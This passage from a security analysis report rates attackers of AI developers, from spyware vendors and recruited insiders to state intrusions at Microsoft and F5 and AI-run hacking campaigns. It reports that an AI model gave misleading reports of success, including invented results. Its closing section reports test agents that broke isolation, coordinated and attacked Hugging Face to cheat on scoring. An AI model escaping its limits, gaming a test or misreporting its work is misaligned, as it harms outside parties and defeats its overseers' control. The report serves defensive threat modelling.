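| Groups that want money, certain or likely | 9 |
| Other identified users | About 5 |
| Unknown | 48 |

For the first time, Google linked more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. It linked none to North Korea, down from five in 2024. Criminals used nine, up from five in 2024. One criminal group was exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle had a fix, and then sent extortion emails to executives at many companies.

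These counts include only the zero-days that defenders found. Spyware vendors mostly attack phones and browsers, which Google and Apple watch closely. Google thinks it undercounts attacks on firewalls and similar equipment, because few of those devices can run security software. The vendors' lead may therefore be partly due to where researchers look, and state groups could easily be ahead, since the users of 48 zero-days are unknown.

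For an AI developer, the type of target matters more than the order of users. A record 43 of the 90 flaws were in products made for companies, and 21 of those were in security or networking equipment. Google also saw a Chinese campaign steal source code and development documents from technology companies, possibly to find new flaws in their products. A thief with no interest in models could use an AI developer's code in the same way.

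A zero-day alone doesn't put an attacker in the top tiers. The Defense Science Board ranked attackers largely by whether they could find new flaws, but a gang can now use one that somebody else found. Google also believes one attacker has already used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

### Spyware vendors and hackers for hire

A spyware vendor sells a finished service. The customer chooses a phone, and the vendor's software breaks in and copies messages, calls and location, or turns on the microphone. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa. Vendors generally say they sell only to governments.

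A leaked Intellexa offer from 2022 priced a basic package at €8 million for up to 100 successful infections, or at least €80,000 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* gives later details from Amnesty International, including prices of about €9,000 per infection, €1.2 million to reach phones in five more countries and €3 million for spyware that survives a restart. The last price makes sense given that CERT-FR (2025), the French government's cyber security centre, found that the most advanced phone spyware usually doesn't survive a restart and leaves few traces. A new customer therefore needs roughly an OC4 budget to start, but infecting one more phone costs about as much as an OC2 operation.

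The United Arab Emirates shows how a customer can buy more advanced hacking capability. Suspected Emirati operators tried to hack the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor with three different commercial products, in 2011, 2012 and 2016. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, called Mansoor a "million dollar dissident" because of what the last attempt would have cost (Munk School). The Emirates also hired former American intelligence and military staff, who ran hacking campaigns for the country with an iPhone exploit bought from an American company. Three of them agreed in 2021 to pay $1.68 million in penalties, according to The Technology Express.

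With a product like Predator, a government that has no exploit developers can read an engineer's messages about as well as a leading intelligence service could. But the government still can't do most of what that service could do next, such as moving unnoticed through a guarded network to the servers that hold the weights. Bought spyware is therefore a greater threat to algorithmic insights, which people discuss on their phones, than to the weights, a two-terabyte file that is never stored on a phone.

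Governments and courts have made the spyware business more expensive but have not stopped it. The US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. The Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, in 2024, but lifted sanctions on three other people linked to the group at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, Google found that Intellexa was still supplying "extremely capable spyware" to customers. In May 2025 a US jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million for NSO's attack on about 1,400 of its users. That October the judge cut the damages to about $4 million, roughly half the price of one Intellexa package, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

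Hackers for hire sell labour rather than a product, and anyone with a grudge or a lawsuit can be a customer. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective, earned more than $4.8 million over about five years by arranging for Indian hackers to steal emails from his clients' opponents, including American climate campaigners. A judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023. The hackers mostly sent deceptive emails, which is OC2 work, and the clients needed no skill of their own. A competitor could use such a firm against an AI developer without ever learning exactly what it did.

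### Recruiting people

Intelligence services recruit employees with money, ideology, threats or affection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two American examples. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years because she opposed American policy, and accepted little money beyond her expenses. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow on and off over about 22 years for cash, diamonds and bank deposits worth $1.4 million. The FBI identified him after paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for Hanssen's file, several times what Moscow had paid him.

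Smaller bribes can be enough to recruit an insider. In 2023 prosecutors charged two US Navy sailors with passing military information to China. One of them, Wenheng Zhao, admitted taking nearly $15,000, a tenth of Operation Zero's price for a Word exploit. AI researchers earn far more than sailors, but Williams earned about as much as an AI researcher and betrayed his employer for less than two years' pay.

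Coercion often begins when a recruiter persuades the target to do a small improper favour, then threatens to reveal it. Seduction works more slowly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the small social world of frontier researchers makes it easier for a recruiter to meet the right person. Both methods can turn an unwilling target against the recruiter, and a frightened employee may go to the security team.

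An intelligence service can also train its own agent to get a job at the target. Preparing an agent takes years, but a service that already has trained agents can send one to any company that becomes interesting, so the delay may be much shorter than that. North Korea uses a cheaper version of this method when its workers take remote jobs under false identities.

Elicitation is the cheapest method because the target never learns they were recruited. Someone at a conference dinner asks a researcher about their work, and the researcher answers. The questioner needs enough technical knowledge to steer the conversation and recognise a useful answer, and people with that knowledge are harder to hire than hackers.

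The experts in RAND's 2026 study rated human intelligence threats highly feasible for every category from OC1 to OC5. This seems to conflict with the 2024 scores, which put bribery out of reach for OC1 and OC2, but the two panels probably rated different things. The human routes that the 2026 study names as open to amateurs depend on people being careless or talkative, and do not include bribery or planted staff. Only three of the 20 experts in 2026 listed human intelligence as a speciality. The rating is therefore only weak evidence that an amateur could run a spy, though it is good evidence that anyone can benefit from careless talk.

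### Devices and people nearby

In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a rented car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for attacking its Wi-Fi. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Dutch military intelligence stopped the team and put them on a plane home.

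The trip's four air fares, rented car, radio equipment and about $40,000 in cash would fit easily within an OC3 budget. A criminal group could not have bought the diplomatic passports, which probably kept the men out of prison. The exposure still did Russia considerable harm. The Dutch published the officers' names and photographs, and a laptop from the car held traces of earlier work in Switzerland, Brazil and Malaysia. Bellingcat then searched for vehicles registered at the same address as one officer's car and found 305 people who might belong to his unit.

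The GRU later found a way to do similar work without travelling. The security company Volexity reported in 2024 that a group it linked to the same service had connected to an organisation's Wi-Fi in Washington through hacked computers in neighbouring buildings. A developer would not detect this kind of attack by watching for strangers in its car park.

A hidden device can listen for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a microphone that needed no power supply of its own. The Americans found it seven years later. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room before talks on oil revenues worth billions of dollars. The device was the cheap part of both operations, and the hard part was finding a believable reason to be in the room. Cleaners, builders and office equipment suppliers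 already have a reason to be there.

### Comparing the routes

The costs below come from the cases and price lists above where they exist. The delays and the entries for elicitation are rough judgements.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Risk of exposure | Can the attacker reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought firewall exploit | Up to $200,000 | Days to weeks if one is for sale | Low at first, then the maker fixes the flaw | Yes, against any owner of the product until the fix |
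| Bought phone exploit | $2 million to $20 million | Weeks to months | Low, but each use adds to it | Yes, perhaps for months |
| Spyware service | About €8 million to start, then about €9,000 a phone | Weeks to months for a contract | Moderate, since researchers hunt for known products | Yes, while the vendor supplies updates |
| Recruited employee | About $15,000 to $1.4 million in known cases | Months to years | High for the employee | Only at that employer, sometimes for decades |
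| Planted job applicant | Years of training, though the target pays the salary | Months to years | Moderate, at hiring and afterwards | Yes, with a new employer if nobody notices |
| Elicitation | A conference ticket and travel | Days to months | Low | Yes |
| Hidden device | A cheap device and a costly pretext | Weeks to months | High during placement, then low | Only in that room |
| Team near the building | Tens of thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | High | The equipment, but not officers whose names are public |

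A private buyer with $1.5 million, only slightly more than the OC3 ceiling, could pay for a firewall exploit and for an insider at the price Operation Zero actually paid Williams. That might be enough against a poorly defended developer. But the buyer would find it much harder to replace the exploit once the firewall's maker fixed the flaw, recruit a willing employee, or keep its own people out of prison after a failed attempt.

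State protection therefore matters most for routes with a high risk of exposure. An analyst can ask which routes each attacker could afford and which it could survive being caught using. An extortion crew with $10 million might afford every route in the table except the more expensive phone exploits, but a crew that fears arrest would keep to routes it can use from another country.

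## Checking the tiers against known intrusions

An analyst can check the tiers assigned to likely attackers against what state hackers have done to technology companies. The public record is small, but it covers five intrusions in useful detail. Each was at a company that, like an AI developer, holds valuable code and runs services that many others depend on.

| Case | Way in | Time inside | What the hackers took | Who noticed | Who got the blame |
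|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 to 2010 | A zero-day in Internet Explorer | Probably months; no public entry date for Google | Source code and other trade secrets | Google | China, by Google |
| SolarWinds and Microsoft's source code, 2020 | A tampered software update | Up to 23 months at SolarWinds, a few weeks in Microsoft's code | Government email, parts of Microsoft's code | FireEye, a customer | Russia's SVR |
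| Storm-0558 at Microsoft, 2023 | Login tokens forged with a stolen key | At least six weeks in some mailboxes | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | The State Department, a customer | A group tied to China |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2024 | A guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks before discovery | Executives' email, then source code | Microsoft | Russia's SVR |
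| F5, 2025 | F5's own software, exposed to the internet | About 20 months | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | Not public | China, by unnamed people |

### The five cases

In Operation Aurora, employees at Google and other companies opened web links that exploited a browser flaw. Google's engineers traced the attack to a server in Taiwan, where they found signs of attacks on more than 30 other companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the attackers' targets included the code behind account logins, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their login keys. Google later linked the Aurora group to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558, the group behind the 2023 intrusion. The group seems to have wanted the same kind of thing 14 years apart, though a hacking contractor's past jobs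 may not predict its next ones.

SolarWinds' chief executive dated the first breach to as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The intruders hid a back door in an update to Orion, the company's program for managing networks. The Washington Times (2021) reports that they compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, out of some 18,000 organisations they could have entered.

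Microsoft, one of the companies, found that the intruders first opened a source code file in late November 2020 (Microsoft, 2021). They searched the code for passwords and keys, and downloaded small parts of the code for Microsoft's cloud, email and device management products. Microsoft forbids its staff to keep live credentials in code and found none there, so a routine rule limited the damage from an unusually elaborate operation.

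Storm-0558 used a signing key, which lets its holder create the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft made the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, stopped that year after the process led to a major outage, and had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a coding mistake meant it also gave access to business and government mailboxes.

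By March 2024 Microsoft had examined 46 explanations and still did not know how the group got the key. The group may have taken it during an intrusion between April and August 2021, when it used the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before the group stole it.

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers also known as Cozy Bear. Microsoft (2024) explains that they tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid lockouts. One password worked, on a test account without multi-factor authentication. They used that account to take over an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems, then used the application to give themselves access to mailboxes. They first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

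Microsoft (2024) said in January that it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used secrets from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was still trying to evict them. An analyst who recorded the case in January would have missed the source code access, which is the part most relevant to an AI developer.

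F5 makes software that directs and protects web traffic for 85% of the Fortune 500. Insurance Journal (2025), citing people whom F5 had briefed, reports that hackers got in through a copy of that software after staff ignored the security advice F5 gives its customers. They moved to the company's virtual machines and then did almost nothing for more than a year, a tactic for outlasting the logs many companies keep. F5's security chief conceded in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls were "uneven". F5 had no evidence that the hackers had altered its code.

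The largest case of 2026 is a weaker test for a technology company because the named victims are police forces, finance ministries and other government bodies. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) reports that a group tied to an Asian country compromised at least 70 organisations in a year. The security firm Palo Alto Networks called it the widest campaign by a single government group since SolarWinds. The software company SAP may be a closer match. Jones' *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (2026) reports that unknown attackers reached its GitHub environment. The investigation was still under way in late November.

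### Strong groups, easy entries

Comparing what each group can do with what its way in required gives a rough test of the tiers. The categories below are judgements.

| Case | Group's likely reach | Category the way in required | Ordinary measure that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | OC4 | OC3 to OC4 | Tighter access to code repositories |
| SolarWinds | OC5 | OC4 to OC5 | No live credentials in code, which protected Microsoft |
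| Storm-0558 | OC4 to OC5 | Unknown for the theft, OC4 for the forgery | Retiring the key on time |
| Midnight Blizzard | OC5 | OC2 | A second login check on the test account |
| F5 | OC4 | OC2 to OC3 | Updating the software and taking it off the open internet |

Two of the five groups got in by a route that a much weaker attacker could have used. In a third case, poor handling of a key made the theft far more useful to the attacker than it should have been, and the Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". Inferring the SVR's tier from how it got in would badly underrate it. It would also be a mistake to assume that only SL5 would have helped against the SVR, because the test account lacked a control that many companies already require.

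Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's 2025 investigations, supports the same reading. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by deceptive phone calls at 11%.

An operation can require skill even when the entry is easy. Midnight Blizzard sent its traffic through ordinary home internet connections and understood Microsoft's permission system well enough to turn a test account into access to executives' mail. An OC2 attacker with the same password might have found nothing of value.

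Closing the easy route may not end the attack either. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes. Midnight Blizzard increased its password guessing as much as tenfold in the month after Microsoft exposed it. Both groups fell back on simple methods, perhaps because they had no elite method ready or didn't think the target was worth using one on. A developer with good basic security would probably have stopped those second attempts.

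### How victims find out

Most detection starts with someone reading a log. The State Department paid for a premium Microsoft service that recorded each time a program opened a mailbox. Its staff learned which programs normally did so and wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when the pattern changed. The rule had given false alarms before, and its June 2023 alarm looked like it could be normal activity, but the staff investigated anyway. An AI developer could do the same for its weights by listing the programs that normally read them and investigating any other program that tries to.

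The Commerce Department had not bought the premium log, so it had no records of its own past activity to search. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed that they had first gained access on 6 June.

Odd account behaviour is another common clue. The security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation after noticing that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login. A colleague rang the employee, who had not registered it. Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard by reviewing logs of how programs used its mail system, helped by years of experience with the group.

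Outsiders also notice intrusions that victims miss. Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of its 2025 cases themselves, while outsiders such as police and security firms reported 34%. The attackers announced the remaining 14%, usually to demand money. Outsiders had reported 43% a year earlier, so victims seem to be improving. But in the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases, a customer found the break-in at its supplier.

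Dwell time varies greatly by type of attacker. The median across all Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but it was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers with false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders hide on network equipment, averaged 393 days. A company that keeps logs for the standard 90 days would have lost those from the first 303 days of such an intrusion, including any record of how it began.

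BRICKSTORM also appeared in the F5 intrusion, according to Insurance Journal, and F5 has since put detection software on its own devices. These dwell times exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true figure for espionage is probably longer than 122 days.

### How investigators name a culprit

Investigators usually start with the servers and internet addresses that the intruders used. Microsoft recognised some of Storm-0558's servers from earlier work. The US government then used a legal order to get a copy of one server's disk from the American company hosting it, which helped identify another compromised account. Microsoft thinks an earlier disruption had pushed the group onto servers that were easier to recognise. Microsoft found that matching addresses did not work against Midnight Blizzard, because the group routed its traffic through home internet connections that changed too quickly.

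Investigators then compare the malicious code with samples from older cases, looking for shared passages, passwords or mistakes. They also look at the intruders' active hours, holidays and written language. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking spies who controlled their back doors through public GitHub pages. The pages' history preserved two years of orders, which affected victims in 23 countries. This is unusually rich evidence, but the spies' language alone doesn't identify their employer.

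The choice of victims can further narrow the list of likely attackers. Storm-0558 read the mail of officials preparing the US Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. That target fits a Chinese intelligence service better than a criminal gang, but it would also fit several other governments with an interest in those talks.

Governments can add secret intelligence that companies lack. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into Cozy Bear's network in 2014 and watched people enter its office through a security camera. Such intelligence can show who was behind an intrusion when evidence from servers and code is inconclusive, but the public rarely sees it and has to trust the agency.

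American agencies use words such as "likely" for the probability of a conclusion and "high confidence" for the quality of the evidence behind it. In January 2021 they called the SolarWinds intruders "likely Russian in origin", and in April they named the SVR with high confidence. Companies use the same words more loosely. Microsoft's "high confidence" that Storm-0558 is a distinct group, for example, doesn't establish who gives it orders.

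The evidence for attribution is weaker in the F5 case. F5 blamed a state but did not name it. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) and Insurance Journal both cite unnamed people who blamed China, but both stories come from Bloomberg's reporting, so they count as one source. China called the claim groundless. The use of BRICKSTORM, which Mandiant connects to a suspected Chinese group, makes China's involvement more plausible.

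Some intruders plant misleading clues, known as false flags. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data copied to make it look like a North Korean group's code. Researchers at Kaspersky spotted the forgery, and American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's GRU. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had been using an Iranian group's tools and servers, so investigators who relied on that evidence alone would have blamed Iran.

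Shared tools weaken attribution even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain group carried out an intrusion, then finds a tool that appears in 80% of that group's intrusions and 4% of everyone else's. The tool is 20 times as common in the group's intrusions, so the probability rises to about 95%. If other hackers adopt the tool and use it in 40% of their intrusions, finding it raises the probability only to about 67%.

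Attacks run by AI agents make it harder to identify the team responsible. The Hacker News (2026) describes hacking platforms that automate entire attacks, and one attack that abused CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool. Software that runs around the clock doesn't reveal its operators' working hours or holidays, and a language model can write new code that doesn't resemble a group's older tools. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign*, reports that researchers suspect a hacker of building custom tools with a language model, yet they still linked the campaign to China. The choice of victims and secret intelligence still help with attribution, but they identify a country more clearly than a particular team.

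### Correcting for what nobody found

Records of known intrusions overrepresent clumsy attackers, who are easier to detect. Suppose defenders find 80% of OC3 operations against technology companies but only 10% of OC5 operations, and the record contains eight OC3 cases and one OC5 case. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives an estimate of about ten operations in each tier (8 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.1), although OC3 operations are eight times as common in the record.

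The estimate for OC5 is very uncertain because it rests on a single case. If defenders detect 10% of such operations, there is a 35% chance that they would have found none out of ten, and about a 5% chance that they would have found at most one out of 46. The assumed detection rate matters just as much. A single case implies 20 operations if the rate is 5%, and two if it is 50%.

The same problem affects any share that a security company publishes. CrowdStrike based its figure of 58% for China-linked groups on the targeting it observed. If it saw half of all Chinese operations but only a quarter of everyone else's, the true share would be about 41%. If those detection rates were reversed, it would be about 73%.

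Experts still disagree about how many elite operations go undetected, because the detection rate can't be calculated from known intrusions alone. A developer can measure part of it on its own network by hiring testers to imitate a patient intruder and counting how often its staff notice. If the staff catch one test in ten, 10% is a reasonable starting figure for OC4. The figure for OC5 should be lower, since the best state teams are probably harder to detect than anyone the developer can hire.

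## How AI tools change what each tier can do

People seem to have done most of the hacking in those five intrusions. RAND defines its categories by people, time and money, so a tool that does skilled work cheaply lets attackers in each category achieve more, even if the definitions stay the same. By the end of 2026 there was good evidence of this for ordinary intrusions, but very little for the long, hidden operations that stealing model weights would probably require.

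### Attacks run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including major technology companies, and a handful of confirmed successes. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets and approved a few important steps, often spending minutes on a task that took Claude hours. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firms testing their clients' defences.

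Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic could see little of what the group did without Claude, so the 80% to 90% figure may overstate AI's share of the whole operation.

Artex, which US officials link to the suspected Chinese breaches at the CIA and FBI, started as a free program for defenders. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026, and hackers adapted it. According to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, it mostly tries known flaws that the victim has not fixed, and it relies on outside AI models. Officials think it let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but nobody has said how serious the breaches were. The developer withdrew the code in October,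 though copies still circulate. Microsoft says that Salt Typhoon, one of China's best-known hacking groups, uses Artex, which anyone could have downloaded.

A smaller operator built a similar system called SecFlow. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, traces it to targets in six countries and confirms break-ins at a Beijing district government, an education company's AI platform and a university's campus card system. SecFlow could switch between Claude and two Chinese models, so a ban by one developer would not have stopped it. After one agent wrongly reported a success, more than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning work based on the false report.

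Criminals have mainly gained speed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes Google's findings about a group whose agents collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups have used the same free AI platform against more than 100 organisations. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries.

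However, reaching more targets does not always mean compromising more of them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a lone hacker who attacked more than 460 targets, some by hand and some with an AI agent. The agent's attacks compromised no targets, while the manual attacks took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 servers. The agent then exposed the operation by putting the hacker's files on the open internet, where the researchers found them.

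Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a Russian-speaking criminal stole one AI vendor's keys to several developers' models, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in much the same way. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to get it failed. A method that rarely works can still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt tenfold, a budget that paid for five attempts pays for fifty. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works rises from about 10% to 64%.

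### Tests and forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in December 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is weaker than some models built since, on a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. No defenders were watching the network and the test did not penalize setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have stayed hidden.

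In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Two years of expert review had missed the problem. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget.

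If the price of a given AI ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates, the same work would fit an OC2 budget in about 11 months and an OC1 budget in less than two years. That rate comes from benchmarks and may not hold for research. The $100,000 also excludes the researcher's expertise, and a criminal group could not have bought access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. HAWK's failure exposed nobody's weights because it was not yet in use, but the encryption that developers do use may be less safe than before. AsiaOne reports that the US National Security Agency said in December that discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

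Forecasts are weaker evidence. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That now looks too cautious, because in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI and cyber attacks in June 2026. Google's chief threat analyst told The Hacker News that defenders can assume every attacker now uses AI in some way. Agencies and security companies see more attacks than outsiders do, but they publish little of the evidence for such statements, and the companies also sell protection.

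### What AI has not been shown to supply

None of these operations recruited an employee, entered a building or planted a device. AI can write a recruiter's messages and may help a fake applicant through a job interview, but a person still has to take the bribe or carry the device into the building. Of the eight attack vectors that RAND considers out of reach for actors below OC4, AI might help with three: weakening encryption, extracting a model through queries, and reading secrets from physical traces.

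AI tools don't protect attackers from prosecution either. A lone hacker in a country that cooperates with foreign police is as exposed as before.

AI's effect on attackers' patience is harder to judge. Software can easily wait for years, but in the known cases attackers used AI to move fast. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive hacking tools, says the speed reduces stealth and depth. The Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 seems to have handed its access to other teams for the longer work that followed. The F5 intruders did almost nothing for more than a year, and no public case shows an AI agent doing the same. But quiet operations are the hardest to discover, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

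### Do the tiers merge or rise together?

Anthropic argues that the tiers are merging because AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It says investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. One of its cases is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to exploit a previously unknown flaw on at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. The hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, so other people paid for the AI.

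In another case, a group in China that included two undergraduates used automated research to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Some of the findings may have been useless, but the group also produced working exploits for several kinds of equipment, so RAND's 2024 zero-day scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low now. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google believes a criminal group used a zero-day developed with AI's help, the first that Google has identified doing so.

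The opposing view is that AI tools make every tier more capable without closing the gaps between them. Strong groups use the same tools and have more resources to use with them. Anthropic describes a Russian group, consistent with Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents monitored which security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. A hobbyist could copy this process but would not have the group's stolen hotel records or its list of Ukrainian officials to track.

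AI tools help a category more when more of its work is done on computers. Suppose AI does 90% of hands-on computer work. A criminal gang of ten that works entirely online could then achieve the same with one person, which is the headcount of OC1 and OC2. If half of the 100 people in an OC4 operation do hands-on computer work, while the rest handle informants, break into buildings or manage the operation, AI cuts the first 50 people to five, and the operation still needs 55. The 50% is invented, and checking the AI's false reports would use up some of the savings, but the example shows how the lower categories could move closer together while OC4 and OC5 keep most of their lead in work done away from computers.

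The entries below are judgements based on these cases.

| Category | What AI adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Competent use of known flaws against many targets | The skill to spot the AI's false reports, and a way to hide |
| OC2 | Work that once needed a small team, sometimes including new flaws | Insiders, money for long operations |
| OC3 | Much of the hands-on labour of an OC4 team | Legal cover, power to intercept communications |
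| OC4 | More operations at once, and quick replacement of exposed tools | Access built up over decades |
| OC5 | More targets for each scarce specialist | Little, apart from trusted people |

Access to the strongest models may become a new difference between tiers. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models from December 2025 to August 2026, apart from one case of distillation, and says its safeguards make those models much less useful to hackers. A state that stole such a model could use it without the safeguards, and the theft would move that state into a higher tier.

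### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI to search their own code for flaws. They have the complete source code, and a flaw they fix is closed to every attacker. AI also lets them read far more logs than before. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, and mapped the operation within ten days of detecting it. An AI developer can also use its newest model before any customer can.

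AI-run attacks are also conspicuous. The 2025 group's agents sent requests faster than any human could, and the persistence of the activity helped Anthropic notice it. But attackers can avoid a developer's monitoring by running their own copy of a model. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a Chinese group of breaking into companies' cloud systems to run a downloadable model there.

A defender gains only if it installs the fixes. Frontier developers can probably do that within hours or days, but many of their suppliers can't. Attackers reached OpenAI through free software packages and Mercor through an AI tool, so a developer that improves its own defences may still be exposed through a small company that hasn't changed anything.

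### Ranking attackers by how they use AI

Analysts need another way to rank attackers if skill no longer shows who is dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying these parts would give a score of zero to someone who had built a working weapon but not yet used it, so the paper adds them. The score ranks cases by how much concern they deserve and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

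The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in it. Only 54 accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and those accounts had the highest scores on average. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it probably underrepresents the most careful attackers.

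The 2025 Chinese group scored 100 for risk, yet it used 30 recorded techniques, the same number as some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its software linked the steps of an attack so that Claude could move from one to the next. Guru and colleagues expect the quality of this linking software to separate dangerous attackers from ordinary ones. That distinction may not last, since free tools such as Artex now offer something similar to anyone.

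Zhang's six ratings, by contrast, describe the attacker without measuring how well they use AI, so that a test can then measure what a particular model adds. In its threat model, a developer could similarly assign a category based on the attacker's people, time and money, then note which attack vectors AI has made easier. A two-person crew might rate OC3 for finding software flaws but stay at OC2 for bribery. The note needs a date because it will be outdated within months.

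### AI agents as attackers

The Hugging Face break-in had no human attacker. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking ability, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

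METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had three investigators at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. With more than a thousand long transcripts to read, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in it. The overall account is probably sound, but the exact counts are less certain.

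The attack doesn't fit any single tier of RAND's scale. Its 700 attackers were seven times the OC4 headcount, but it began on 11 July and was winding down a day later, which matches OC1 for duration. If a day of an agent's work equals one working day, 700 agents working for two days comes to about six person-years, a little more than the five in an OC3 operation. The agents had no budget of their own, because OpenAI was paying for the computers. The 1,200 that found each other were at most 6% of those running, so a developer can't be very reassured by good behaviour from most of its agents.

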